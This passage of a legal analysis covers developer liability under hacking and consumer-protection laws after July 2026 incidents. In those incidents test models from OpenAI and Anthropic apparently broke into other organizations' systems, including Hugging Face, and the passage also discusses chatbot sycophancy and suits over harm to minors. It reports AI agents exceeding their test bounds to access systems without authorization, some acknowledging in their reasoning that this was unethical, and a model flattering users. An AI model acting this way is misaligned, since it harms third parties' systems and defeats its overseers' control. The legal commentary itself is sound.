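
How far the ruling extends depends on how an agent works. Perplexity's assistant acts through a browser on the user's machine, but many agents use a remote browser on the developer's servers, which looks more like what Power Ventures did. If the user is the one who accesses a site, responsibility could also shift to the user when an agent goes somewhere it should not. ZwillGen (2026) considers responsibility for agents online an open question.

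### Models that nobody told to break in

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. *Amazon v. Perplexity* does little to help the developers, because no customer was directing these models. If anyone accessed those systems in the legal sense, it was presumably the company running the test.

The difficulty is intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with a confession. They would, but the replacement also supplies the missing intent. A company is guilty of a federal crime when an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A model is not an employee or a legal person, and no employee appears to have wanted it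 to enter anyone else's computer.

Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a charge under the current act. Critics have long called the CFAA too broad, but Johnson points out that it may be too narrow in these cases.

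The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees, arguing that only the first company to which this happened could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents no developer can deny knowing what its models can do. But knowing about a risk is different from intending the result. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests, each with a 1 in 500 chance of ending in a break-in. The chance of at least one break-in is about 86 percent. A manager who knows these figures cannot claim surprise, but has not chosen to enter any particular computer. Criminal law usually calls that recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk.

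### The recklessness provision and its limits

The act contains a recklessness standard in section 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, three lawyers who advise companies, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that a developer could face liability under this provision for running a highly capable model with safeguards deliberately disabled and some connection to outside networks. They add that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

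Their argument has a gap because the statute applies "recklessly" to the damage and still requires the access to be intentional. The provision covers someone who breaks into a hospital's computer to look around and recklessly crashes it, but not someone who recklessly runs a test from which a model escapes, unless a court treats the decision to run the test as intentional access to whatever the model later reaches. A neighboring clause punishes anyone whose unauthorized access causes damage, even without recklessness, but it also requires intentional access.

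The act also limits liability by defining "damage" as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying confidential files without altering or blocking anything may not qualify.

The same lawyers rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself far faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centers. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and nearby states, held that the government only had to prove he intended the unauthorized access. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

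*Morris* therefore defeats some defenses. A programmer cannot escape the act because the program was acting without further instructions, or because the harm was larger than planned. Cohen and her colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a judge let owners sue over a remote software update that allegedly damaged their cars. In both cases, however, the defendants had meant to reach other people's machines:

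| Case | Did a person intend the program to reach the machines? | Did a person intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris's program, 1988 | Yes | No |
| Porsche's software update | Yes | No |
| The July 2026 incidents | Apparently not | Apparently not |

The best way to establish knowledge here is through willful blindness. Federal courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. An employee who saw signs that a model was reaching outside systems and chose not to look further might meet that test. This would depend on internal messages and logs, which may differ greatly between the two companies. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for its test, whereas Anthropic attributed its incidents to a configuration error, which sounds more like ordinary carelessness.

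A plaintiff suing under section 1030(g) has a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor but must still prove the intent that the act requires. A company that had to investigate an intrusion would meet the $5,000 threshold. But the same section bars suits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, and a developer could argue that this covers a model that escapes its test. State officials who cite the incidents in consumer-protection cases avoid the problem, because those laws do not require intent to hack.

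The sums are also smaller than in the biometric cases, because a victim could recover its costs but not a multiple of them or a fixed amount per person. For a large developer, the main risk under the CFAA is a criminal case and its effects on the company's reputation, contracts and executives.

### A presidential order, and no charges

On June 2, 2026, a few weeks before the disclosures, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Cohen and her colleagues, section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order mentions people who use AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose. This wording fits criminals who use AI as a tool better than it fits a developer that loses control of a test.

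A president can decide which cases prosecutors pursue first, but only Congress can change the requirement of intent. In the deterrence formula, the order raises the chance of investigation much more than the chance of conviction. It also gives the government wide discretion, since the same administration or the next one can reorder the priorities without anyone's approval.

Prosecutors had not publicly charged any company or employee over the incidents by October 2, 2026, when Johnson's article still treated charges as hypothetical.

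The threat may change conduct anyway. Cohen and her colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards in a test, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. Such a record helps a company that took the risk seriously, but it can hurt one that wrote down a serious risk and went ahead, because recklessness means knowingly taking such a risk. A company that expects to be sued therefore has reason both to weigh the danger properly and to put less in writing.

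### A suit under California's hacking law

On September 29, 2026, a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco over one of the intrusions, into the AI platform Hugging Face. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* quotes its claim that the company "straightforwardly violated California law". LASST chose the state's hacking law, CDAFA, which forbids a person to "knowingly" and without permission access a computer "or cause [it] to be accessed". The word "cause" makes CDAFA a better fit than the federal act for a suit against a developer, because LASST need not argue that OpenAI itself accessed the computer. The Ninth Circuit read CDAFA in Perplexity's favor, but a federal court's reading of a state law does not bind California's courts.

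Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under CDAFA. LASST therefore brought its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, a California statute that forbids unlawful business practices and so lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws. Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organization can meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter the practice, as long as the time did not go into the lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's account that its staff diverted "dozens of hours" to briefing regulators and the public. OpenAI will probably attack this point first, because a group that exists to work on AI safety may struggle to show that such briefings diverted staff from its usual work.

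*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges employees or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". To prove knowledge, the complaint also cites an outside evaluator's finding that some agents described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. No established rule attributes a model's reasoning to the company that runs it. If courts adopted one, developers would have a reason to stop keeping human-readable reasoning, which is one of the few ways to find out what an agent was doing.

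LASST also cites California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 1, 2026. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule removes this defense but does not create a new kind of liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm, and a plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim.

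Much of the case may depend on how a judge classifies OpenAI's likely defense that nobody at the company knew. LASST can argue that this is the forbidden excuse reworded, because it blames the model. OpenAI can argue that it is only denying knowledge, which the plaintiff has to prove under the hacking law. OpenAI's reading seems closer to the text, but it would leave the rule against that excuse with little effect wherever a law requires knowledge. The rule would still work well in negligence cases, where the plaintiff only has to show that the company was careless.

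OpenAI has called the Hugging Face incident serious and said it has taken action in response, but its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told *WIRED* that the suit is "completely without merit".

LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorization, either directly or through its agents. OpenAI already has that duty, but a company that violates an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge who issued it can act at once. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the injunction would lead OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models. The word "knowingly" weakens the proposed order, since another accidental intrusion might not violate it.

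Whitmer also told *WIRED* that a nonprofit was suing because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not acted, for what Whitmer called "structural reasons". Whitmer did not say what these were, but one may be that AI companies depend on each other's models, customers and goodwill. If so, private enforcement of the hacking laws has a weakness that the Illinois biometric act lacks, because the few companies with a right to sue may have good commercial reasons not to.

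### The bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. At a hearing the day before, Hawley had argued that AI agents are products and that people who make a product recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the plan as making developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

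The provisions listed in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, would make developers liable for more than the word "reckless" suggests. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is the language of negligence. Operators, the people who run an agent, would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss. Both state attorneys general and the federal government could bring cases.

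This would solve the intent problem, since prosecutors could focus on the precautions. It would also bring the law closer to Calfee and Craswell's model, in which each further precaution lowers the chance of liability. But nobody has defined reasonable precautions for a model that can hack, and nearly every leading model now can. Letting up to fifty states also enforce a vague criminal standard would make selective enforcement easier.

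At the hearing, Ohm went further than the senators. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports proposals to let consumers sue when an agent commits a cyberattack, and to impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for deaths and serious injuries. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply equally to all technologies. The bill could not make the July incidents a crime, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

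### The effect on outside researchers

The intent requirement protects developers, but not outside researchers who look for flaws in AI systems, because they test those systems on purpose. These researchers are also easier to deter than a large company. A graduate student without a lawyer, who would gain a publication but might lose a career, is unlikely to be risk-neutral in Becker's sense.

Researchers feared prosecution under the CFAA well before chatbots. In 2016, a group of academics sued the government because they wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited. The court let their case proceed, unlike *Poe v. Ullman*, in which the plaintiffs could not challenge a law that the state almost never enforced. In 2020, a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA.

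After *Van Buren*, most tests of a chatbot are probably legal under the act. A researcher who uses an ordinary account to coax a model into giving forbidden answers breaks the company's terms but doesn't enter any part of the system that is closed to them. Testing a downloaded model raises no question of access. The legal risk is higher when a test exposes other users' data or reaches the company's internal systems. It is also higher if the company closes the researcher's account and the researcher opens another, since under *Power Ventures*, access after revocation is unauthorized.

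In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Bailey helped develop the department's approach. The policy covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, if the work is designed to avoid harm and the findings are used mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. This reassures researchers, but the policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also covers only security flaws, while much AI research concerns other problems, such as whether a model discriminates, gives dangerous medical advice or deceives its users.

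*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper also proposed protecting researchers from account suspension, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for them, because a company can stop research by closing accounts without going to court. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support.

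Companies can object that anyone caught misusing a model will claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to disclose the flaws they find partly answers this objection, since criminals rarely report them. Unlike the 2022 policy, a company's promise covers civil suits and can extend to flaws unrelated to security. But only a statute could bind every company, since each can write its promise as narrowly as it likes or withdraw it.

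The Hawley–Murphy bill would also affect researchers. They increasingly use AI agents to probe other systems, which would make them operators under the bill, and some build their own agents, which would make them developers. Without an exemption for good-faith research, a law meant to make the laboratories more careful could expose researchers who check the laboratories' work to the same criminal penalties.

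## Consumer-protection suits against chatbot makers

State attorneys general can avoid the hacking laws' intent requirement by arguing that an AI developer violated consumer-protection statutes by misleading its customers about safety. Every state has a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which officials have long used against false advertising, dishonest car dealers and predatory lenders. Between June and November 2026, at least ten states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and some want a court to stop the company from developing or testing new models.

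### What "unfair" and "deceptive" mean

The state laws are based on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Congress created the FTC in 1914 and banned "unfair methods of competition". It considered listing the banned methods, but the lawmakers who negotiated the final text reported that "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field" and that Congress would have to start again as soon as it had finished a list. In 1938 Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" so the FTC could protect consumers as well as competitors. Most states adopted some version of that wording in the 1960s and 1970s.

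Regulators and courts have since developed more definite tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Silence counts if it leaves a false impression. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes a version of the test that also requires the practice to work to the consumer's detriment. The state usually does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that a particular person believed the claim and lost money.

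The test for unfairness has changed more. The FTC once asked, among other things, whether a practice was immoral or offended public policy, and critics thought this let commissioners ban whatever they disliked. Since 1994 the federal statute has required a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Florida's courts have used both tests, and the complaint relies on both. The choice could matter because a jury applying the older test can find it unfair for a chatbot to encourage a teenager's self-harm without weighing the chatbot's usefulness to millions of other people.

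### How the penalties add up

Florida's statute allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Willful violations include those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The penalty provision does not specify what counts as one violation. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has "millions" of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. The table is based on an assumed 2 million users, including 30,000 under 13.

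| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 50 misleading advertisements | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each user under 13 | 30,000 | $300 million |
| Each user | 2 million | $20 billion |
| Each of 100 conversations per user | 200 million | $2 trillion |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the penalties could reach "billions of dollars", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Judges can award less than the maximum and usually do. In a 2020 case over pelvic mesh, a California judge found about 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson, mostly misleading brochures and other marketing, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum. An appeals court later reduced the total from $344 million to $302 million because the state had not proved what salespeople said in conversation.

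New Mexico's case against Meta over child safety is a closer comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that a jury there imposed a $375 million penalty. New Mexico's statute allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. Both totals are close to the second row of the table. A penalty that size would be serious, but the complaint values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so the company would probably worry more about orders that change its products.

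### Florida sues first

In April 2026, Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The accused gunman had allegedly used ChatGPT. On June 1, Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in rural Highlands County.

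Four of the ten counts rely on the consumer-protection statute. The others include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance, and all except fraud name Altman personally. The complaint alleges that Altman made the product decisions and overruled staff who wanted more safety testing. A personal judgment could deter an executive more than a judgment against the company, which the executive may treat as a business cost.

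One of the four counts rests on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires parental consent before a website knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. States can enforce COPPA directly, but only in federal court. Florida therefore argued that breaking COPPA is also an unfair practice under state law, and it disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint. In July OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that this count depends on federal law, a move Florida called "preposterous". In September a federal judge returned the case to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Florida can therefore put its case to a local jury.

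Two weeks later, on September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction while the case continues. Reuters' *Florida asks court to bar OpenAI from developing new models* (2026) reports that the state wants to bar OpenAI from developing models without outside oversight, keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the company from giving the chatbot "human attributes". *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) adds that the state objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language and to features that prolong conversations. The motion cites several intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including the one at Hugging Face, as evidence of danger.

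The motion argues that OpenAI's leaders, who had publicly supported a slowdown, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". This is a weak legal argument because a company can support a rule for the whole industry and still oppose an order that stops only its own work while competitors continue. Florida's statute also covers trade or commerce, and OpenAI has not yet sold anyone in Florida an unfinished model that is still in San Francisco. The requests about children and advertising are easier to connect to Florida consumers.

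### Eight suits on one day

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, as was every member of a 15-state group that began investigating the Hugging Face intrusion in August. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the states sued separately because they want local juries to hear the cases. They seek civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adopts certain safeguards.

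The suits make the same claim that states had just used successfully against Meta, that a company misled the public about the safety of a product used by children. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over social media addiction among teenagers, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

*Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* (Filips, 2026) describes Arizona's case as one about deceptive practices and risks to minors. Zweifel-Keegan treats the five counts in Arizona's complaint as a guide to the suits that rely entirely on consumer-protection law.

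**1. False statements about safety.** Arizona says OpenAI made false claims about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, its App Store rating and the extent of human oversight. According to Zweifel-Keegan, all eight states make the same core allegation, that OpenAI marketed its products as safe while rushing their safety testing.

Rushed testing can make an advertisement deceptive. In a 1972 case about a sunburn remedy, the FTC announced the principle that a company making a factual claim about its product implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. Without that basis, the advertisement is misleading even if the product works. A state can therefore use OpenAI's internal testing records to challenge its public statements.

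Florida's complaint has the most detailed account of the testing. It says OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o, released in 2024, in one week, though the work required months. An employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A member of the catastrophic-risk team reportedly described the process as "squeezed". OpenAI had published a framework that promised extensive evaluation. The company said in 2024 that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, was using GPT-4o when he had long conversations with ChatGPT before his death by suicide in April 2025.

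The strength of this theory depends on which statement the state challenges. "Safety is core to our mission" is probably too vague for a court to call true or false. "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which the complaint quotes from OpenAI's marketing, is more concrete, though the word "helps" gives the company some room to defend it. A promise to run particular tests is easy to check, but few consumers read the documents that contain such promises, so the state would have to persuade a jury that the promise affected anyone's choice. The state would also need an expert to explain why a week of testing was too short, since no law sets a minimum.

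**2. Concealing features that encourage dependence.** Arizona calls ChatGPT's human-like manner and its sycophancy (agreeing with users and flattering them) "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users. A company does not have to disclose everything about its product, so the state must show that OpenAI's silence created a false impression. Users can see that ChatGPT sounds friendly, but they may not realize that friendliness can make its advice worse. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission helps the states prove that the company knew of the problem, although OpenAI disclosed it publicly and withdrew the update.

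**3. An unfairly dangerous design.** Arizona argues that releasing an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks is unfair in itself, regardless of anything OpenAI said. Under the modern federal test, a death by suicide is plainly a substantial injury, and a distressed 14-year-old may not be able to avoid it. The third part of the test is harder for the state, because a jury has to consider ChatGPT's benefits. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or getting things done, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Even with a low average, there can still be a small group of very heavy users, who are most at risk. The state could also narrow the question by comparing ChatGPT with the same product plus age checks, which would keep most of the benefits.

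**4. Unlicensed professional advice.** Arizona says that ChatGPT offers medical, legal and accounting advice that is "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate". State law requires a license for those professions. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports, citing a law firm's analysis, that regulators seldom object when a doctor or lawyer uses AI but scrutinize products sold as replacements for one. OpenAI's marketing will therefore matter, and Florida's complaint quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". But applying this theory could also restrict accurate answers to people who cannot afford a professional.

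**5. Concealing the escaped models.** Arizona argues that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting July intrusions from consumers. The claim's weak point is that the intrusions harmed other organizations, while the statute protects buyers. Arizona has to show that ChatGPT's users would have cared about the intrusions, perhaps because a company that cannot contain a model in a test may also fail to control the one they are using.

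The other states add claims under their own laws. Arkansas sues under its minors' privacy statute and for negligence, nuisance and defective design. Montana uses its general privacy law, which bans design features that significantly prolong a minor's use of a service without consent. Iowa cites harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties.

Arkansas seeks $10,000 per violation and a pause on advanced model testing, as Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. A judge would have to word such an order carefully, because the states' main complaint is that OpenAI tested too little, and developers find out through testing whether a model is dangerous.

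### California and public nuisance

In mid-November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Florida and Arkansas had also alleged public nuisance, but a California court has much clearer authority over OpenAI's research because the company has its headquarters in San Francisco.

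A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as health or safety. The classic examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. Nuisance can therefore cover people who never used the product, whereas consumer-protection law mostly concerns those who did. The remedy is abatement, a forward-looking order that requires the defendant to remove the danger or pay to have it removed. The sums can be large. New Mexico won a $567 million abatement order against Meta in August 2026, on top of the jury's penalty.

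State courts disagree about whether a product can be a nuisance. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. The California precedent helps the state, but lead paint was already in people's homes. The state will have to show that a model still in development threatens the public now, and the intrusions are its best evidence.

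### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI has publicly answered the October suits by listing its safeguards. It says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, users under 18 need a parent's permission, and the version for teenagers limits content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, added that the company wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

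OpenAI's legal arguments are clearest in private suits over the Florida State shooting. In three of them, it argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a "product" under product-liability law (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These defenses help OpenAI less against the states, because consumer-protection laws cover services as well as products, and false advertising is illegal whether or not a crime follows.

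OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one victim has asked the court to reject this defense. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so the states' claims about OpenAI's marketing are fairly safe from it. Their claims about ChatGPT's answers are more vulnerable. Florida, for example, wants a judge to forbid a chatbot to say "I", which would have the government control the wording of text that people have chosen to read.

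A third defense is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is why social networks are seldom liable for their users' posts. OpenAI listed it among its defenses against the suit by Adam Raine's parents. The defense is difficult because ChatGPT writes its own answers. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not protect text that an AI composes. OpenAI could reply that a model only recombines what people have written, but that would be hard to reconcile with its claims about what its models can do. Section 230 also cannot protect OpenAI's own advertisements.

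The most useful ruling on these defenses came in a case against Character.AI. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company in 2024, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Both sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

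### Character.AI and the company that cannot pay

Character.AI's chatbots play characters, including cartoon figures, and some have presented themselves as therapists or doctors. After the 2024 suit, several states investigated the company and identified possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy laws. Pennsylvania brought an enforcement action, which PYMNTS describes as a leading example of the new interest in unlicensed advice. Kentucky sued in January 2026.

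The company then went bankrupt. On October 14, the day of the eight suits against OpenAI, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states ask for protections for children and users' data in any sale of the business and reserve the right to challenge a sale, but they do not demand payment in the notice. Character.AI has voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but the states worry that the restrictions are incomplete and that a buyer could remove them.

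Bankruptcy law explains why the states focused on the sale. A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against a company, but a state can continue a suit to enforce its consumer-protection laws, and a court can still set a penalty. But to collect the money, the state has to join the other creditors. If the company is liquidated under Chapter 7, civil penalties rank behind ordinary unsecured debts, so the state will often receive nothing. Shavell described this limit, where a company ignores any liability beyond what it owns.

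Timing can further limit what a state recovers, because it usually can't reach money that a startup paid out before the suit. In August 2024, about two months before the mother's suit, Google hired Character.AI's founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a licensing deal, and much of the money went to the company's investors and staff. Startups often distribute money this way, so the payments need not reflect a plan to avoid liability.

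The company is left with an app and a large archive of private conversations, some of them with children about their mental health. The archive is a danger to users and also one of the few things a buyer might want. The bankruptcy code restricts sales of personal data that would break the company's own privacy policy, and the court can appoint an ombudsman to advise it. The states may therefore have more influence over the sale than they would have had over a penalty. A buyer that must accept permanent limits will offer less, which will leave less money for the other creditors.

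### What the FTC can do

The FTC enforces section 5, the original federal ban, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can impose a penalty, now more than $50,000 per violation, when a company breaks an existing order or certain rules, including the one under COPPA. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away its main way of recovering money for consumers in court. The FTC therefore relies heavily on consent orders, settlements that typically last 20 years and expose the company to penalties for later violations.

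Some of these orders require a company to delete a model as well as the data behind it. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but for a time it gave that choice only to users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union, which all had laws on biometric data. It turned the feature on for everyone else. Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the models it had built from users' photos.

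In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that collected children's data without parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. In 2023 the drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face-recognition images and the models built from them after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

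The WW case resembles Florida's COPPA claim against OpenAI. Florida alleges that ChatGPT collects data from children under 13 and that OpenAI uses conversations to improve its models. If a court agreed, it might order OpenAI to delete models. Leading models are trained on an enormous mixture of sources, and there is no reliable way to remove the influence of a few thousand conversations without retraining. Deleting a small model trained on one dataset takes away roughly what the company gained from the violation, but OpenAI's loss could be thousands of times larger than its gain. A judge might find that excessive. The earlier orders offer little guide to what a court would impose over a company's objection, because companies accepted them in settlements.

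The FTC also has broad powers to investigate. It demanded documents from OpenAI in 2023, and in 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. On October 14, 2026, it reportedly sent new demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each over 50 pages long. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The combination suggests a deception theory like Arizona's, in which the FTC would check what the companies told customers against their records. The agency can issue such demands without accusing a company of wrongdoing, and they may not lead to a case. The FTC can also change course under new leadership, as it did when it canceled an earlier order against the maker of an AI writing tool.

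### Are these laws enough?

Dickinson's argument that general-purpose law is ready for AI looks strongest here. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in 2023 that there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". PYMNTS describes attorneys general using old consumer-protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws "in lieu of" statutes written for AI. A false claim about a chatbot misleads people in the same way as a false claim about a vitamin, and a general ban covers products that legislators did not foresee. Congress gave up on listing unfair practices in 1914 for the same reason. It has had trouble agreeing on an AI statute, but states did not need one to sue over a model released in 2024.

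The usual reply is that such laws don't tell companies in advance what they must do. A developer can't tell from the word "unfair" how many weeks of testing a model needs, what kind of age check is adequate, or when a friendly tone becomes a dark pattern. OpenAI will learn the answers from juries in Highlands County and elsewhere, which may disagree. A specific statute can settle such questions before anyone is hurt. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so each company knows what it must write down.

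The uncertainty affects OpenAI's competitors too. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, so Meta urged its competitors to adopt the measures it had accepted. Other chatbot makers can study the complaints and copy the terms, but they have no assurance that this will protect them. In Calfee and Craswell's terms, they may do too much or too little to comply with the law.

Suits under general consumer-protection law can also lead to special statutes. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert 2026) argues that Florida's suit probably gives other plaintiffs a model and shows lawmakers which problems may need a statute. Officials would still need a general ban for the practices a statute missed. The case for a special statute is strongest for requirements such as testing and age checks, where companies need to know the standard in advance, and weakest for false advertising, which companies already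 know is illegal.

### Would federal preemption stop the suits?

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for legislation to override those laws, because a president cannot do so alone. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for such legislation.

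These proposals were mainly about statutes written for AI. The House version exempted requirements under general laws that treat AI like comparable products. The White House recommended that states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety but not penalize developers for a third party's crimes. Under rules like these, Arizona's false-advertising claim would almost certainly survive, but claims that blame OpenAI for the Florida State shooting might not.

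An order to stop developing models falls between these two cases. Florida and Arkansas rely on general statutes, but no court applies those statutes to cars or vitamins by requiring independent guardrails before research can continue. OpenAI could argue that such an order is in effect AI regulation. A state could answer that courts regularly stop companies from selling dangerous products, and that only the product is new. The outcome would probably depend on the wording of any federal exception. So far, most of the political debate has been about statutes, not injunctions.

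A narrower form of preemption already applies to Florida's claim about children's data, because COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with its rules. The Ninth Circuit has held that this does not block state claims over conduct that COPPA also forbids, and Florida has framed its count that way. That ruling does not bind Florida's courts, but it is a helpful precedent for the state.

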